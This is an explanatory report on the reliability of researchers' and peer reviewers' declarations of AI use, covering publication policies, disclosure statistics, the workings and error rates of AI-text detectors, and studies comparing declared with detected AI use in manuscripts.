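# Can self-disclosure of AI assistance be trusted in scientific evaluation and oversight?

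## What is declared, under which rules, and what it means for a declaration to be accurate

A declaration of AI use, also called a disclosure or self-label, is a signed or otherwise attributable statement in which a researcher reports whether and how they used AI to prepare a piece of work. Journals, conferences and research funders began asking for these statements in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text and writes in reply to instructions). At first they mostly asked authors, but many publishers and some conferences now also ask the people who judge the authors' work.

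### Peer review and the reviewer's use of AI

In peer review, scientists judge each other's work before a journal publishes it or a funder pays for it. A journal editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, the reviewers, who report on its faults and merits. The editor then accepts the manuscript, rejects it or asks for changes. Large computer science conferences work similarly, except that an area chair, a senior researcher in charge of a batch of submissions, reads the reviews and recommends a decision. Editors and area chairs rarely check a paper as closely as they expect reviewers to, so they depend on the reviews.

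Confidentiality is the most common reason for restricting reviewers' use of AI, because reviewers handle other people's unpublished work. Under *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) that most leading medical journals follow, reviewers should not upload a manuscript to an AI system that cannot assure confidentiality unless the authors explicitly agree. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) banned generative AI from its grant reviews for the same reason, in *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023). To get a useful critique from a chatbot, a reviewer has to give it much of the application, and nobody can guarantee where that material goes next.

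Editors and funders also want the reviewer's own judgement. *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, from the British public funder UK Research and Innovation, says that assessors are chosen for their expertise and valued for their "unique perspectives". If three reviewers paste a paper into the same model, the editor may receive something close to one opinion three times, and that opinion may be lenient. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference. Human reviewers had given the papers an average of 4.3 points out of 10, while GPT-5 gave 6.8 and Llama 4 and Qwen3 each gave 7.9. Human scores for accepted and rejected papers differed by 1.53 points and GPT-5's by 0.87, while the other two models hardly separated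 the groups. Newer models may do better, but an area chair who does not know which scores came from a model cannot correct for the difference.

Disclosure also bears on accountability. COPE (2023), a position statement from the Committee on Publication Ethics, rejects AI tools as authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. They cannot take responsibility for a review either. A reviewer who passes on a model's mistaken objection is responsible for it, and an editor who knows that a model was involved has a reason to ask how the objection arose.

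### How the rules developed

COPE's statement of 13 February 2023 ruled out AI authorship and required authors to report which tool they used and how. ICMJE adopted similar guidelines that year. Both texts were short and concerned authors, and most of the detail came later. ICMJE (2026) announced a separate section on AI in January 2026, under which authors, editors and reviewers should name the tool they used and what they used it for. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers* adds that reviewers must follow the journal's stated policy or ask permission before using AI.

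Most leading journals now require authors to declare AI use. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) classified the policies of 5,114 journals from the top quarter of the citation rankings. In January 2025, 3,556 of them (70%) required a declaration, 1,529 had no identifiable policy, 27 banned AI outright and 2 allowed it without requiring a declaration. By October, nearly 800 more required one, bringing the share to roughly 85%. Such rules are less common at leading computer science conferences. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found them at 35 of 65. Most of the 35 borrow from the policies of four professional societies, none of which specifies what details a declaration must contain.

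Two recent sets of rules are much more specific. JAMA Network, the American Medical Association's group of journals, updated its guidance in August 2026. According to RheumNow's summary, *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), authors may not use AI to generate references or to draft opinion pieces and letters. They may use it to prepare a manuscript, search the literature or translate if they declare this in the acknowledgements. The declaration must give the software's name, version and manufacturer, the dates of use, and how and where the authors used it. Authors need not declare grammar and spelling checks. The editors hold authors responsible for all content, whether people or software produced it, in a passage reproduced in NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026).

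ICLR went further for its 2027 conference and made an AI-use section compulsory in every submission. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to declare AI help with tasks that include proposing hypotheses, writing proofs, implementing methods, interpreting results and translation. It only recommends declaring AI help with drafting parts of the paper, editing code or improving readability. ICLR 2026 had a broader rule that required authors to declare any use of a language model, including routine language editing. The number of ICLR papers that declare editing could therefore fall from 2026 to 2027 even if no author changes how they use AI.

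### Permission with a duty to declare, and prohibition

Rules for reviewers differ more sharply, because many venues prohibit AI use that others only ask reviewers to disclose. Fichtl and colleagues collected the reviewer policies of 111 venues in May 2026. Of 48 leading medical journals, 28 (58%) prohibited reviewers from using AI and 18 allowed some uses. Of 63 conferences in AI and language processing, 13 (21%) prohibited it, 32 allowed some uses and 17 had no policy. An earlier study of the top 100 medical journals, reported by AJMC (2024), found that 46 prohibited AI in peer review and 32 permitted limited use. The samples differ, so the figures do not establish a trend.

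Reviewers who are allowed to use AI are not always required to declare it. Of the 26 top-ranked AI conferences in their survey, Fichtl and colleagues list only ICLR as requiring reviewers to disclose AI use, though the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *BMJ* also require it. UKRI lets assessors use AI to refine the language of a review, as long as they enter no part of the application, but it addresses its request for transparency to applicants. Elsevier, one of the largest journal publishers, does ask reviewers to disclose AI use. According to *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026), they may use a private tool to improve the wording and structure of a report they wrote themselves, provided they never paste in the manuscript. They should then add a short disclosure statement.

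ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* is the most demanding disclosure rule. It requires reviewers who use a language model to generate or edit any part of a review to also submit the original assessment they wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model. If a reviewer used AI to write the original, or if the original differs substantially from the final review, ICLR treats this as misrepresentation and may reject every paper the reviewer has submitted.

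Where a venue forbids AI use, a reviewer who truthfully discloses it admits to breaking the rules. JAMA Network has required reviewers to answer questions about AI use since 2023, while its guidance bars them from entering a manuscript into an external AI tool. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, examined the answers at 13 of the network's journals and found that very few reviewers disclosed any use, "possibly because of guidance forbidding such use". The low count therefore doesn't show how many reviewers followed the guidance and how many used AI without disclosing it.

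NIH instead has reviewers sign a certification before the meeting that they understand its ban and will comply. Because this is a promise about future conduct rather than a report of what reviewers did, it gives NIH no count of AI use. Wellcome's *Funders joint statement* from British funders, revised in June 2026, likewise bars reviewers from putting confidential applications into generative AI tools, and it asks applicants to acknowledge AI output as good practice.

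Even under a permissive rule, an honest declaration can still be a confession. Most venues that let reviewers use AI to polish their prose forbid them to hand it the judgement (the *LLM Policy* of ICML, another machine learning conference, offered both a ban and limited permission in 2026). A reviewer at such a venue can safely declare using AI for grammar, but declaring its use for the assessment would admit a breach of the rules. Reviewers therefore have less reason to hide that they used AI, but may still be tempted to misstate what they used it for.

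### Three claims in one statement

In Elsevier's suggested wording, reviewers name the tool, give their reason for using it, and state that they reviewed and edited the content and take full responsibility. They are therefore claiming that they used AI, that they used it for a certain purpose, and that they checked the output. Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. For example, a reviewer who had a model write the whole report but declares "language editing" has truthfully disclosed using AI but lied about the purpose.

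People most often leave out the claim about checking. Mohapatra and Pruthi analysed 13,867 declarations from two conferences and found that 98% of those from EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference, and 77% of those from ICLR 2026 contained no statement of responsibility for the AI-assisted work. A template seems to help. ICLR supplied a model paragraph for 2027, and *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the AI-use sections of 160 submissions, most said that the authors had reviewed or verified the AI's work. This does not show that more authors actually checked. Authors who write "We take responsibility" accept blame in advance but report nothing that could turn out to be untrue, which is presumably why ICLR also asks for details in its template, such as two authors having tested the generated code.

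The same 160 papers do little better at describing what AI was used for. One author team wrote that AI had assisted "with writing this paper", which could mean polishing sentences or something much larger. Others named only "research development" or "data generation".

Whether someone used AI to produce a text is the easiest part of a declaration for an outsider to test, because model-written prose has statistical patterns that software can detect, though with errors. However, a reviewer who asks a chatbot to explain the paper and then writes the review unaided leaves no trace in the text. The purpose of the AI use is harder to test. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, point out that a review that a model only corrected, one it expanded from the reviewer's notes, and one it wrote outright can all read alike. They also describe two reviewers whom a text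 detector would rank in the wrong order. The first writes a full assessment and has a model fix the English, which most venues that permit some AI use allow. The second writes the review personally but pastes the confidential manuscript into a consumer chatbot, which breaks the rules without arousing suspicion.

It is almost impossible to tell from a review's text whether the reviewer checked the model's output. An invented reference shows that nobody checked it, but a review without obvious errors may be the result of careful checking or of a model that happened to make none. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia argue that venues need other evidence, such as the reviewer's notes, the edit history of the review form or logs from an approved tool. With a complete enough record, a venue can look up what happened. ICLR demands the original assessment and the chat exchanges, which provide some of this evidence,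 although the reviewer still supplies them.

### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Three terms from medical testing help describe how far to trust a "yes" or "no" in a declaration of AI use. *Prevalence* is the share of reviews for which the reviewer used AI. *Sensitivity* is the share of those reviews for which the reviewer declares it. *Specificity* is the share of reviews written without AI for which the reviewer answers "no".

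In a hypothetical conference with 1,000 reviews, reviewers used AI for 300. Every reviewer must answer a yes-or-no question about AI use, and 10 truthfully answer "yes".

| | Answers "yes" | Answers "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI | 10 | 290 | 300 |
| Did not use AI | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is 30%. Sensitivity is 10 out of 300, or 3.3%, and specificity is 100%. Of the 990 "no" answers, 290 (29%) are false.

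That last figure is the one to compare with the prevalence. Before reading any declaration, an area chair who knew the true rate would put the chance that a given review involved AI at 30%. After reading a "no", the chance is 29.3%. The answer has told the area chair almost nothing. A "yes", by contrast, moves the chance from 30% to practically 100%. In general, with prevalence *p*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, the share of "no" answers that are false is

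*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*].

When *s* is near zero and *c* is near one, this is roughly *p*. In the example, 18% of the "no" answers would still be false if half of the AI users declared their use, and 4% would be if nine in ten did.

Trusting a "yes" assumes that hardly anyone declares AI use they did not engage in. This is plausible, since a false "yes" brings no obvious benefit and may bring trouble. But false "yes" answers must be very rare, because there are so few true ones. If one in a thousand of the 700 non-users ticked the wrong box, about 93% of the "yes" answers would be true. If one in a hundred did, there would be 7 false answers beside the 10 true ones, and the figure would drop to 59%. A reviewer who correctly declares AI use can also still misstate its purpose, so the near-certainty covers only the first of the three claims.

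The calculation also needs a fixed definition of what counts as AI use. According to Zhang (2026) in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, Elsevier exempts authors from declaring basic spelling and grammar checks but expects a declaration when a tool makes substantive changes to sentence structure. *Under-declaration* therefore means only failing to declare AI use that the rules required someone to declare, whether on purpose or by mistake. In the invented example, the question covers every use, so all 290 false answers qualify. At a real venue, some of them would be exempt, and the sensitivity would depend on which uses the rules exempted.

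The conference's organisers would see only the bottom row of the table, with 10 "yes" and 990 "no" answers. That row would be the same whether there were 10 users, 300 or 1,000, provided that 10 of them declared their use honestly. As long as false "yes" answers are rare, the declared share of 1% is a lower bound on the true prevalence, and estimating how much higher the prevalence is requires evidence other than the declarations.

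## How text detectors work as a check on declarations, and where they err

Two kinds of text detector provide evidence of AI use from the text itself, separate from any declaration. A *classifier* scores a single text, so an editor can compare the score with that text's declaration. A *corpus method* estimates how much of a large collection came from a language model but cannot identify which texts did, so a venue can compare the estimate only with the share of people who declared AI use.

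### Classifiers

A classifier gives a text a score, often between 0 and 1, that is higher the more the text resembles model-written prose. The user sets a threshold and treats texts that score at or above it as AI-written. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) explains that a higher threshold produces fewer false positives (human texts flagged as AI) but more false negatives (AI texts missed). The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity, and the false-negative rate is one minus the sensitivity. A conference that punishes people based on a flag needs a high threshold, while a researcher who only wants to count AI use can accept a lower one and correct for the errors afterwards.

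Many free detectors derive their score from how predictable the words are. A language model assigns each word *w* a probability given the words before it, and the detector averages the negative logarithms over the *N* words of the text:

−(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*wᵢ* | *w*₁, …, *wᵢ*₋₁).

*Perplexity* is the exponential of this average. Language models favour likely words, so low perplexity is a sign of AI writing, though people also write predictable sentences. GPTZero, a commercial detector, uses perplexity and how much it varies through the text. Pangram, another commercial detector, instead uses a neural network that its developers trained on human texts and AI-written counterparts.

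The best commercial detectors make few mistakes when a text is purely human or purely AI-written. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on AI-written counterparts from four models. On medium and long passages, Pangram almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse, while an older open-source classifier often did no better than chance. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on newer models. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages and caught nearly every AI passage written from a simple prompt, but all three detectors missed about a quarter of a harder set of AI-written scientific passages. A detector's sensitivity therefore depends on what people asked the model to write and how they asked.

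### Corpus methods

The best-known corpus method treats a collection of texts as a mixture of human and AI writing. Liang, Zhang and colleagues applied it to 1.1 million papers and preprints from 2020 to 2024 in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*. They took human-written paragraphs from before ChatGPT and had a model reduce each to an outline, then write a new paragraph from it, so that the human and AI texts had much the same content. For every word *t* in the vocabulary, they then measured the share of human sentences that contain it, *pₜ*, and the share of AI sentences that do, *qₜ*.

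From these shares they calculated how probable any sentence *X* is if a person wrote it, *P*(*X*), and if a model did, *Q*(*X*). Each is a product over the vocabulary, with a factor *pₜ* (or *qₜ*) for every word present and 1 − *pₜ* (or 1 − *qₜ*) for every word absent. If a fraction *α* of the sentences in a new collection came from a model, the probability of drawing *X* is

(1 − *α*)*P*(*X*) + *αQ*(*X*).

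The *maximum likelihood* estimate of *α* is the value that makes the observed sentences, taken together, most probable. A computer searches between 0 and 1 for the *α* that maximises the sum of the logarithms of that expression over all sentences.

Suppose the estimate uses a single word, which occurs in 2% of human sentences, 10% of AI sentences and 4% of the sentences in this year's papers. The most likely *α*, the share of sentences written by AI, is then (4 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 25%. This doesn't show which sentences make up that 25%, because people use the word too. Using thousands of words makes the estimate far steadier, but the logic is the same.

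Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures with known AI shares from 0% to 25%, and its estimates were always within 3.5 percentage points of the true share. They estimated that a model had substantially modified 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts and 7.7% of those in mathematics abstracts in September 2024. These are shares of sentences, while a count of declarations gives a share of papers. The 22.5% could mean that about a fifth of authors generated whole abstracts or that nearly all authors generated a sentence or two. The method also detects little light editing, since having a model proofread human abstracts raised the estimate by only about one percentage point. At a venue that requires authors to declare proofreading, it would miss much of what they should have declared.

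Word habits also change for reasons other than AI. Liang and colleagues caution that they measured statistical patterns rather than AI use itself, and that new writing fashions or a different mix of authors could shift their results. In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) used a simpler version of the method. He counted papers that contained at least two words from a list of known markers and compared the count with the earlier trend. He found about 730,000 more such papers in 2024 than the trend predicted, or 12% of that year's output, while papers containing two colour words such as "red" and "blue" showed no surplus. He had to choose his markers carefully because several words that researchers had publicised as typical of AI became less common from spring 2024, while other signs of AI use kept increasing.

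### Correcting for a detector's errors

The share of texts that a classifier flags is not the prevalence of AI use, because some flags are false and some AI texts escape. With prevalence *π*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, the flagged share *f* is

*f* = *πs* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *c*).

The first term counts AI texts that the detector catches and the second counts human texts that it wrongly flags. Solving for *π* gives

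*π* = (*f* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The one-word example above is a special case of it, in which the word is a very poor detector with a sensitivity of 10% and a specificity of 98%.

Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran a detector on submissions to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). To measure false positives, they used manuscripts from 2021 to the third quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The detector flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts (0.22%), 13 of 18,303 methods sections and 4 of 12,908 reviewer comments. In 2024 it flagged 23% of abstracts. AACR has also compared that share with what authors declared.

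A false-positive rate of 0.22% means a specificity of 0.9978. The sensitivity is unknown, because nobody knows which of the 2024 abstracts really involved AI. If it was 80%, the prevalence was

(0.23 + 0.9978 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.9978 − 1) = 0.2278 / 0.7978 ≈ 28.6%.

So about 286 out of 1,000 abstracts contained AI text. The detector caught 229 of them and wrongly flagged one or two of the other 714, which gives the 230 flags observed.

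The result depends heavily on the assumed sensitivity of 80%. A sensitivity of 95% would lower the estimated prevalence to 24.0%, and one of 60% would raise it to 38.1%. Raising the false-positive rate from 0.22% to 1% would only change the estimate to 27.8%. Studies usually report the false-positive rate more precisely because it is easy to measure on texts that predate AI writing tools, but uncertainty about sensitivity is the bigger problem when estimating AI use. The epidemiology firm Ausvet, which offers an online calculator for the formula, warns that a result below 0 or above 1 means the assumed error rates do not fit the data.

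An AACR abstract could count as AI text whether a model had written, translated or edited it, and Evanko and Di Natale could not distinguish these cases. A detector may catch nearly all the abstracts that a model wrote but few of those it edited, so its overall sensitivity depends on how many authors used a model in each way.

### Reviews that a person wrote and a model polished

For peer review, the rates for each kind of use come from Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They started with 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, to be sure that people had written them. They had models write new reviews of the same papers, either from the paper alone or by expanding key points from a human review. They also had models polish the human reviews for grammar, flow and clarity while keeping the content, and dropped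 any polished review more than a quarter longer than the original.

The table gives the percentage of reviews that each of five detectors classified as AI-written in the harder of two tests, the one with newer models and more varied prompts. Pangram and GPTZero can also return "mixed", which the table does not count as AI-written.

| Detector | Model wrote it from the paper | Model expanded a person's key points | Person wrote it, model polished it | Person wrote it unaided |
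|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 97.0 | 92.6 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| GPTZero | 96.0 | 89.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1 | 63.1 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| LogLikelihood | 46.0 | 30.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Binoculars | 21.6 | 14.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The two free detectors that hardly ever flagged reviews polished by AI also missed most of the AI-written ones. Pangram and GPTZero are far more useful, but they labeled about one polished review in thirty as AI-written. The rate depended on which model did the polishing. For Pangram it ranged from 0.5% with GPT-5 to 5.5% with a Qwen model, and for GPTZero it reached 9.2%.

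The AACR test could not have revealed this error, because abstracts from 2021 can only show how often a detector flags writing that no model has touched. A polished review presents a person's argument in sentences that a model has partly rewritten, and no archive from before ChatGPT contains such texts. Saha and colleagues set Fast-DetectGPT's threshold so that it flagged none of a calibration set of old human reviews, and it still flagged 4.6% of the polished ones. Evanko and Di Natale's conclusion that detectors find AI text "with virtually no false positives" is right for unaided writing, but a venue that permits polishing also needs to know how often detectors flag polished writing.

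The harm from a 3% error rate depends on how many reviewers polish and how many cheat, and a flag is weaker evidence of cheating when cheating is rarer. Consider a conference that permits polishing with AI and receives 1,000 reviews, of which a model wrote 100, people polished 400 with AI and people wrote 500 unaided. At Pangram's rates, it would flag 97 of the AI-written reviews and about 12 of the polished ones, so 11% of the flags would fall on reviewers who had followed the rules. If a model had written only 20 reviews, the flags would be about 19 and 12, and nearly four in ten would fall on reviewers who had followed the rules.

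Whether a flag on a polished review counts as an error also depends on what the reviewer declared. The flag rightly casts doubt on a declaration of no AI use, but wrongly casts doubt on a truthful declaration of language editing. Detectors also miss many false denials. Pangram classified 74.7% of the polished reviews as human, so it would miss about three quarters of the reviewers who polished with AI and denied any use. GPTZero classified only 10.5% as human and most of the rest as "mixed".

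Some reviewers may declare polishing without knowing that the model did more. When Saha and colleagues also gave the model the manuscript, or left out the instruction to preserve the content, it sometimes added points of its own. A reviewer who didn't compare the edited review with the original could then honestly declare language editing for a review that contained the model's criticisms. Pangram classified around 20% of such reviews as AI-written.

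Pangram Labs, the company behind the detector, announced that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated. Saha and colleagues object that this widely reported figure probably includes reviews with substantial human input, since Pangram also gave the "fully AI-generated" label to over 90% of the reviews that a model had expanded from a person's key points. Pangram almost never flags reviews written without AI, so the 21% is still good evidence that models wrote much of the wording in those reviews, but it does not show how many reviewers let a model judge the paper.

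### Who wrote the words and who had the ideas

Sadeghian, Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues tested that distinction directly in *PeerPrism*. They collected 674 human reviews of 160 papers from two machine learning conferences and used six models to produce about 20,000 variants. In some variants, the model supplied both the ideas and the words. In others, it rewrote a human review, expanded one with further arguments from the paper, or merged one with AI reviews. They labelled the origin of each variant's ideas and the origin of its words separately.

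The detectors Fast-DetectGPT and Anchor distinguished purely human-written reviews from purely AI-written ones with 89% and 90% accuracy, respectively. When a model had expanded a human's review, Fast-DetectGPT classified the result as AI-written 74% of the time and Anchor only 18%. Fast-DetectGPT measures statistical patterns in the wording, which in these reviews came from a model. Anchor compares a review's meaning with that of model-written reviews of the same paper, and an expanded review still follows the human reviewer's criticisms.

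Both results are defensible, because an expanded review is a person's critique in a model's words, with some of the model's arguments added. But the two detectors would lead an editor to opposite conclusions about a reviewer who had declared "I used AI to help with the writing". *PeerPrism* covers only free detectors, and some of its human reviews date from 2023 and 2024, when their writers may already have used AI. Neither limitation can explain such a large disagreement, which shows that a detector's accuracy on entirely human or entirely AI-generated text does not tell an editor what it measures in a mixture of the two.

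### Writers whose first language is not English

Many researchers believe that detectors are unfair to people who write English as a second language. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), a Stanford team tested seven detectors of the time on 91 essays written by Chinese students for TOEFL, an English test, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones as AI-written. The team attributed the gap to the learners' smaller vocabulary and simpler phrases, which give their writing lower perplexity, meaning that a language model can predict it more easily.

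Newer evidence is more reassuring about the leading commercial detectors. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays from real applicants to an American master's programme. Among those who applied before ChatGPT was available to them, GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8% and Pangram 0.3%, even though each person had submitted several essays. The rate was no higher for international applicants or those who had taken an English test. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, found no systematic bias against non-native writers of Czech in three types of detector, one of them commercial. The learners' grammatical errors raised the perplexity of their text above that of native writers' text, so the old explanation that non-native writing has lower perplexity does not hold in every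 language.

Text detectors can still mistake non-native speakers' writing for AI output. *Style as a Confound*, by Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), tested 13 free detectors on more than 100,000 documents, many of them academic manuscripts, that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT was released. False-positive rates ran from 0% to 100%, and the highest were partly due to the test's use of the same untuned threshold of 0.5 for every detector. The comparison of each document before and after a human editor corrected it is more informative. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered MAGE's from 16.7% to 7.6%, although neither version involved AI. One of the paper's three authors works for the editing company. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) also cites a study from this year in which sixteen detectors more often labelled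 essays by learners of English as machine-written.

According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts of under 300 words. The reviews used by Saha and colleagues averaged about 350 words, so many reviews are short enough for this gap to matter. None of these studies tested reviews by non-native speakers, and a venue that wants to use a detector on such reviews would benefit from testing it on its own old reviews first.

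A detector could burden non-native speakers more even if its error rates were the same for everyone. Evanko and Di Natale found that authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to submit text that the detector flagged. If reviewers follow the same pattern and much of the difference comes from permitted language help, non-native speakers will write more of the polished reviews, and Pangram wrongly flags about 3% of such reviews.

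### AI use that leaves no trace in the text

Detectors miss more AI-written text when someone has edited it. After Saha and colleagues altered fully AI-written reviews, the share that Pangram classified as AI fell from 100% to 45%, though it classified another 48% as mixed. A "human" result therefore supports a reviewer's denial of AI use less strongly than tests on unedited text suggest. In 2026, ICML hid marks in the papers it sent to reviewers to avoid relying on prose style.

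Text detectors also miss AI use that came before the writing. If a reviewer has a model explain the paper, check a proof or recommend a decision, and then writes the report unaided, a detector should correctly classify the text as human-written. But that earlier help matters more to an editor than whether a model corrected the punctuation.

The share of reviews that a detector flags cannot be corrected to estimate how many reviewers consulted a model but wrote their own reports. The detector flags their reports at the same rate as those of reviewers who never consulted one. Its sensitivity to this use (*s*) therefore equals its false-positive rate (1 − *c*), so *s* + *c* − 1 is zero and the correction formula has no solution, however many reviews the venue collects.

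## Declared and detected AI use in manuscripts

The most direct way to check authors' declarations of AI use is to run a text detector on the same manuscripts. At most journals studied, far fewer authors declare AI use than detectors suggest. It is much harder to establish how many authors failed to declare it, because most studies compare only the totals and don't check which flagged papers include a declaration.

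### Comparing totals at one publisher

The cancer research association AACR requires authors to declare AI use when they submit a manuscript to its journals. According to Nature's *AI tool detects LLM-generated text in research papers and peer reviews*, the detector Pangram flagged the abstracts of 36% of 7,177 manuscripts that AACR received in early 2025. Authors declared AI use in 9% of submissions.

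If both percentages describe the same manuscripts, there were about 2,584 flagged manuscripts and 646 declarations. Suppose that every author who declared AI use also had a flagged abstract. Then 646 of the flagged manuscripts came with a declaration and the other 1,938, or 75%, did not. Now suppose that none of the authors who declared had a flagged abstract. Then 100% of the flagged manuscripts were undeclared. The totals fit both cases and everything in between. In general, if a detector flags a share *f* of papers and authors declare AI use in a smaller share *d*, the undeclared share of the flagged papers lies between

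1 − *d*/*f* and 1,

as long as *f* and *d* add up to no more than 1.

The totals are more informative about the sensitivity of the declarations, meaning the share of AI users who declared. If all the declared manuscripts were among the flagged ones, at least 36% of manuscripts involved AI and at most a quarter of the users (9 out of 36) declared it. If there was no overlap, at least 45% involved AI and at most a fifth declared it. Undeclared use that the detector missed would lower both shares of users who declared. False flags hardly matter, since Pangram's error rate on AACR's old abstracts implies no more than 16 of them here. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) excerpts the Nature story, which reports that less than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use. This is consistent with the upper limit of a quarter.

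However, AACR's declarations cover AI use anywhere in the manuscript, including in the data analysis, while its detector result of 36% covers only abstracts. Detection rates vary widely by section. In 2024, Evanko and Di Natale found AI text in 23% of abstracts but only 10% of methods sections. Rates also differed between journals, from 12–15% of abstracts at three journals to 28–33% at two others.

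### Matching each paper with its own declaration

Narrowing the range requires checking whether each flagged paper has a declaration of AI use. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, did this for *JAMA Network Open*, a medical journal. They ran the main text of 7,251 articles published between January 2022 and March 2025 through Originality.AI, a commercial detector. It flagged an article if it estimated at least a 50% chance that a model had written more than 10% of the text. They also searched the acknowledgements for the names of language models and checked each match by hand, counting only declarations of help with the writing.

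| | Declared AI help with the text | No such declaration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 189 | 195 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 7,047 | 7,056 |
| Total | 15 | 7,236 | 7,251 |

Of the 195 flagged articles, 189 (97%) had no declaration. Because there were only 15 declarations, the totals alone would have put this share between 92% and 100%, so matching flags to declarations added little here. Matching does show that the two are related. Six of the declarations were in flagged articles, compared with fewer than one expected if declarations had been spread over the articles at random. Some of that surplus probably arose because both flags and declarations became more common over time.

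The 97% is not a rate of rule-breaking, because about half of the period came before JAMA Network introduced its requirement in August 2023. Some of the flags must also be false, since the detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles in the months before AI writing tools became popular. If its average false-positive rate was 1%, about 70 of the 195 flags were mistakes, though around 95% of the remaining flagged articles would still have had no declaration. The search for declarations would also have missed an author who thanked "an AI tool" without naming it.

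Published articles also contain fewer declarations than submissions. Perlis and colleagues found that authors declared AI use in 4.1% of manuscripts submitted to *JAMA Network Open* between September 2023 and May 2025, about twenty times the 0.2% that Wolfrath and colleagues found in published articles. The difference is probably due in part to the submissions being later on average and their declarations covering uses such as data analysis. Editorial decisions probably contributed too. Across JAMA Network's journals, declarations were more common in manuscripts that editors rejected before review than in those they accepted or sent back for revision. Evanko and Di Natale likewise found that AACR's editors were substantially more likely to reject manuscripts before review if they contained AI text. Studies of published papers may therefore undercount both declared and detected use.

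The result is very different in economics. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, collected 56,585 working papers, which economists circulate before journal publication, from 24 series up to October 2026. He searched them for explicit statements that the authors had used generative AI. He also checked the introduction and one body section with a detector trained on economics articles. Among papers from after 2022, about one in eight of those the detector flagged included a declaration of AI use, and the detector flagged about one in seven of those with a declaration. Declaration and detection coincided only slightly more often than expected by chance.

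These fractions imply about eight flagged papers for every seven with a declaration. Matching declarations to flagged papers shows that about 88% of the flagged papers had no declaration. The totals alone would allow any share from 12.5% to 100%, and because they are close, someone who knew only the totals might wrongly conclude that economists declare nearly all of their AI use.

Flags and declarations overlap so little because economists mostly declare uses that a text detector cannot find. About four in five of the declarations that Fourie could classify mentioned tasks such as coding, preparing data, searching or analysis. Using a model to clean a dataset, for example, leaves no trace in a paper's prose. Fourie declares that one model drafted the text of his own paper, a second edited it and a third assisted with code. Much of this disclosure is also voluntary, so economists who don't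 mention AI are often breaking no rule.

Between 75% and 100% of AACR's flagged manuscripts were undeclared, and the matched studies suggest where in that range the figure falls. At *JAMA Network Open*, the detector flagged 40% of the articles with a declaration. At that rate, about 258 of AACR's 646 manuscripts with a declaration would have had a flagged abstract, and 90% of the flagged manuscripts would have been undeclared. At the rate of one in seven found among the economists, the figure would be 96%. These estimates are rough because both rates come from other detectors and other kinds of paper. But the figure could be as low as 75% only if every author who declared AI use had a flagged abstract, and neither matched study found anything close to that.

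### The ratio of 40 to 1

The most widely reported figures come from a study by He and Bu, published in PNAS on 24 February 2026. They searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or 0.1%, declared the use of an AI writing tool. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. For that last quarter, they estimated about 40 papers with signs of AI use for every one that declared it. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* reported this as one in 40 suspected papers declaring AI use.

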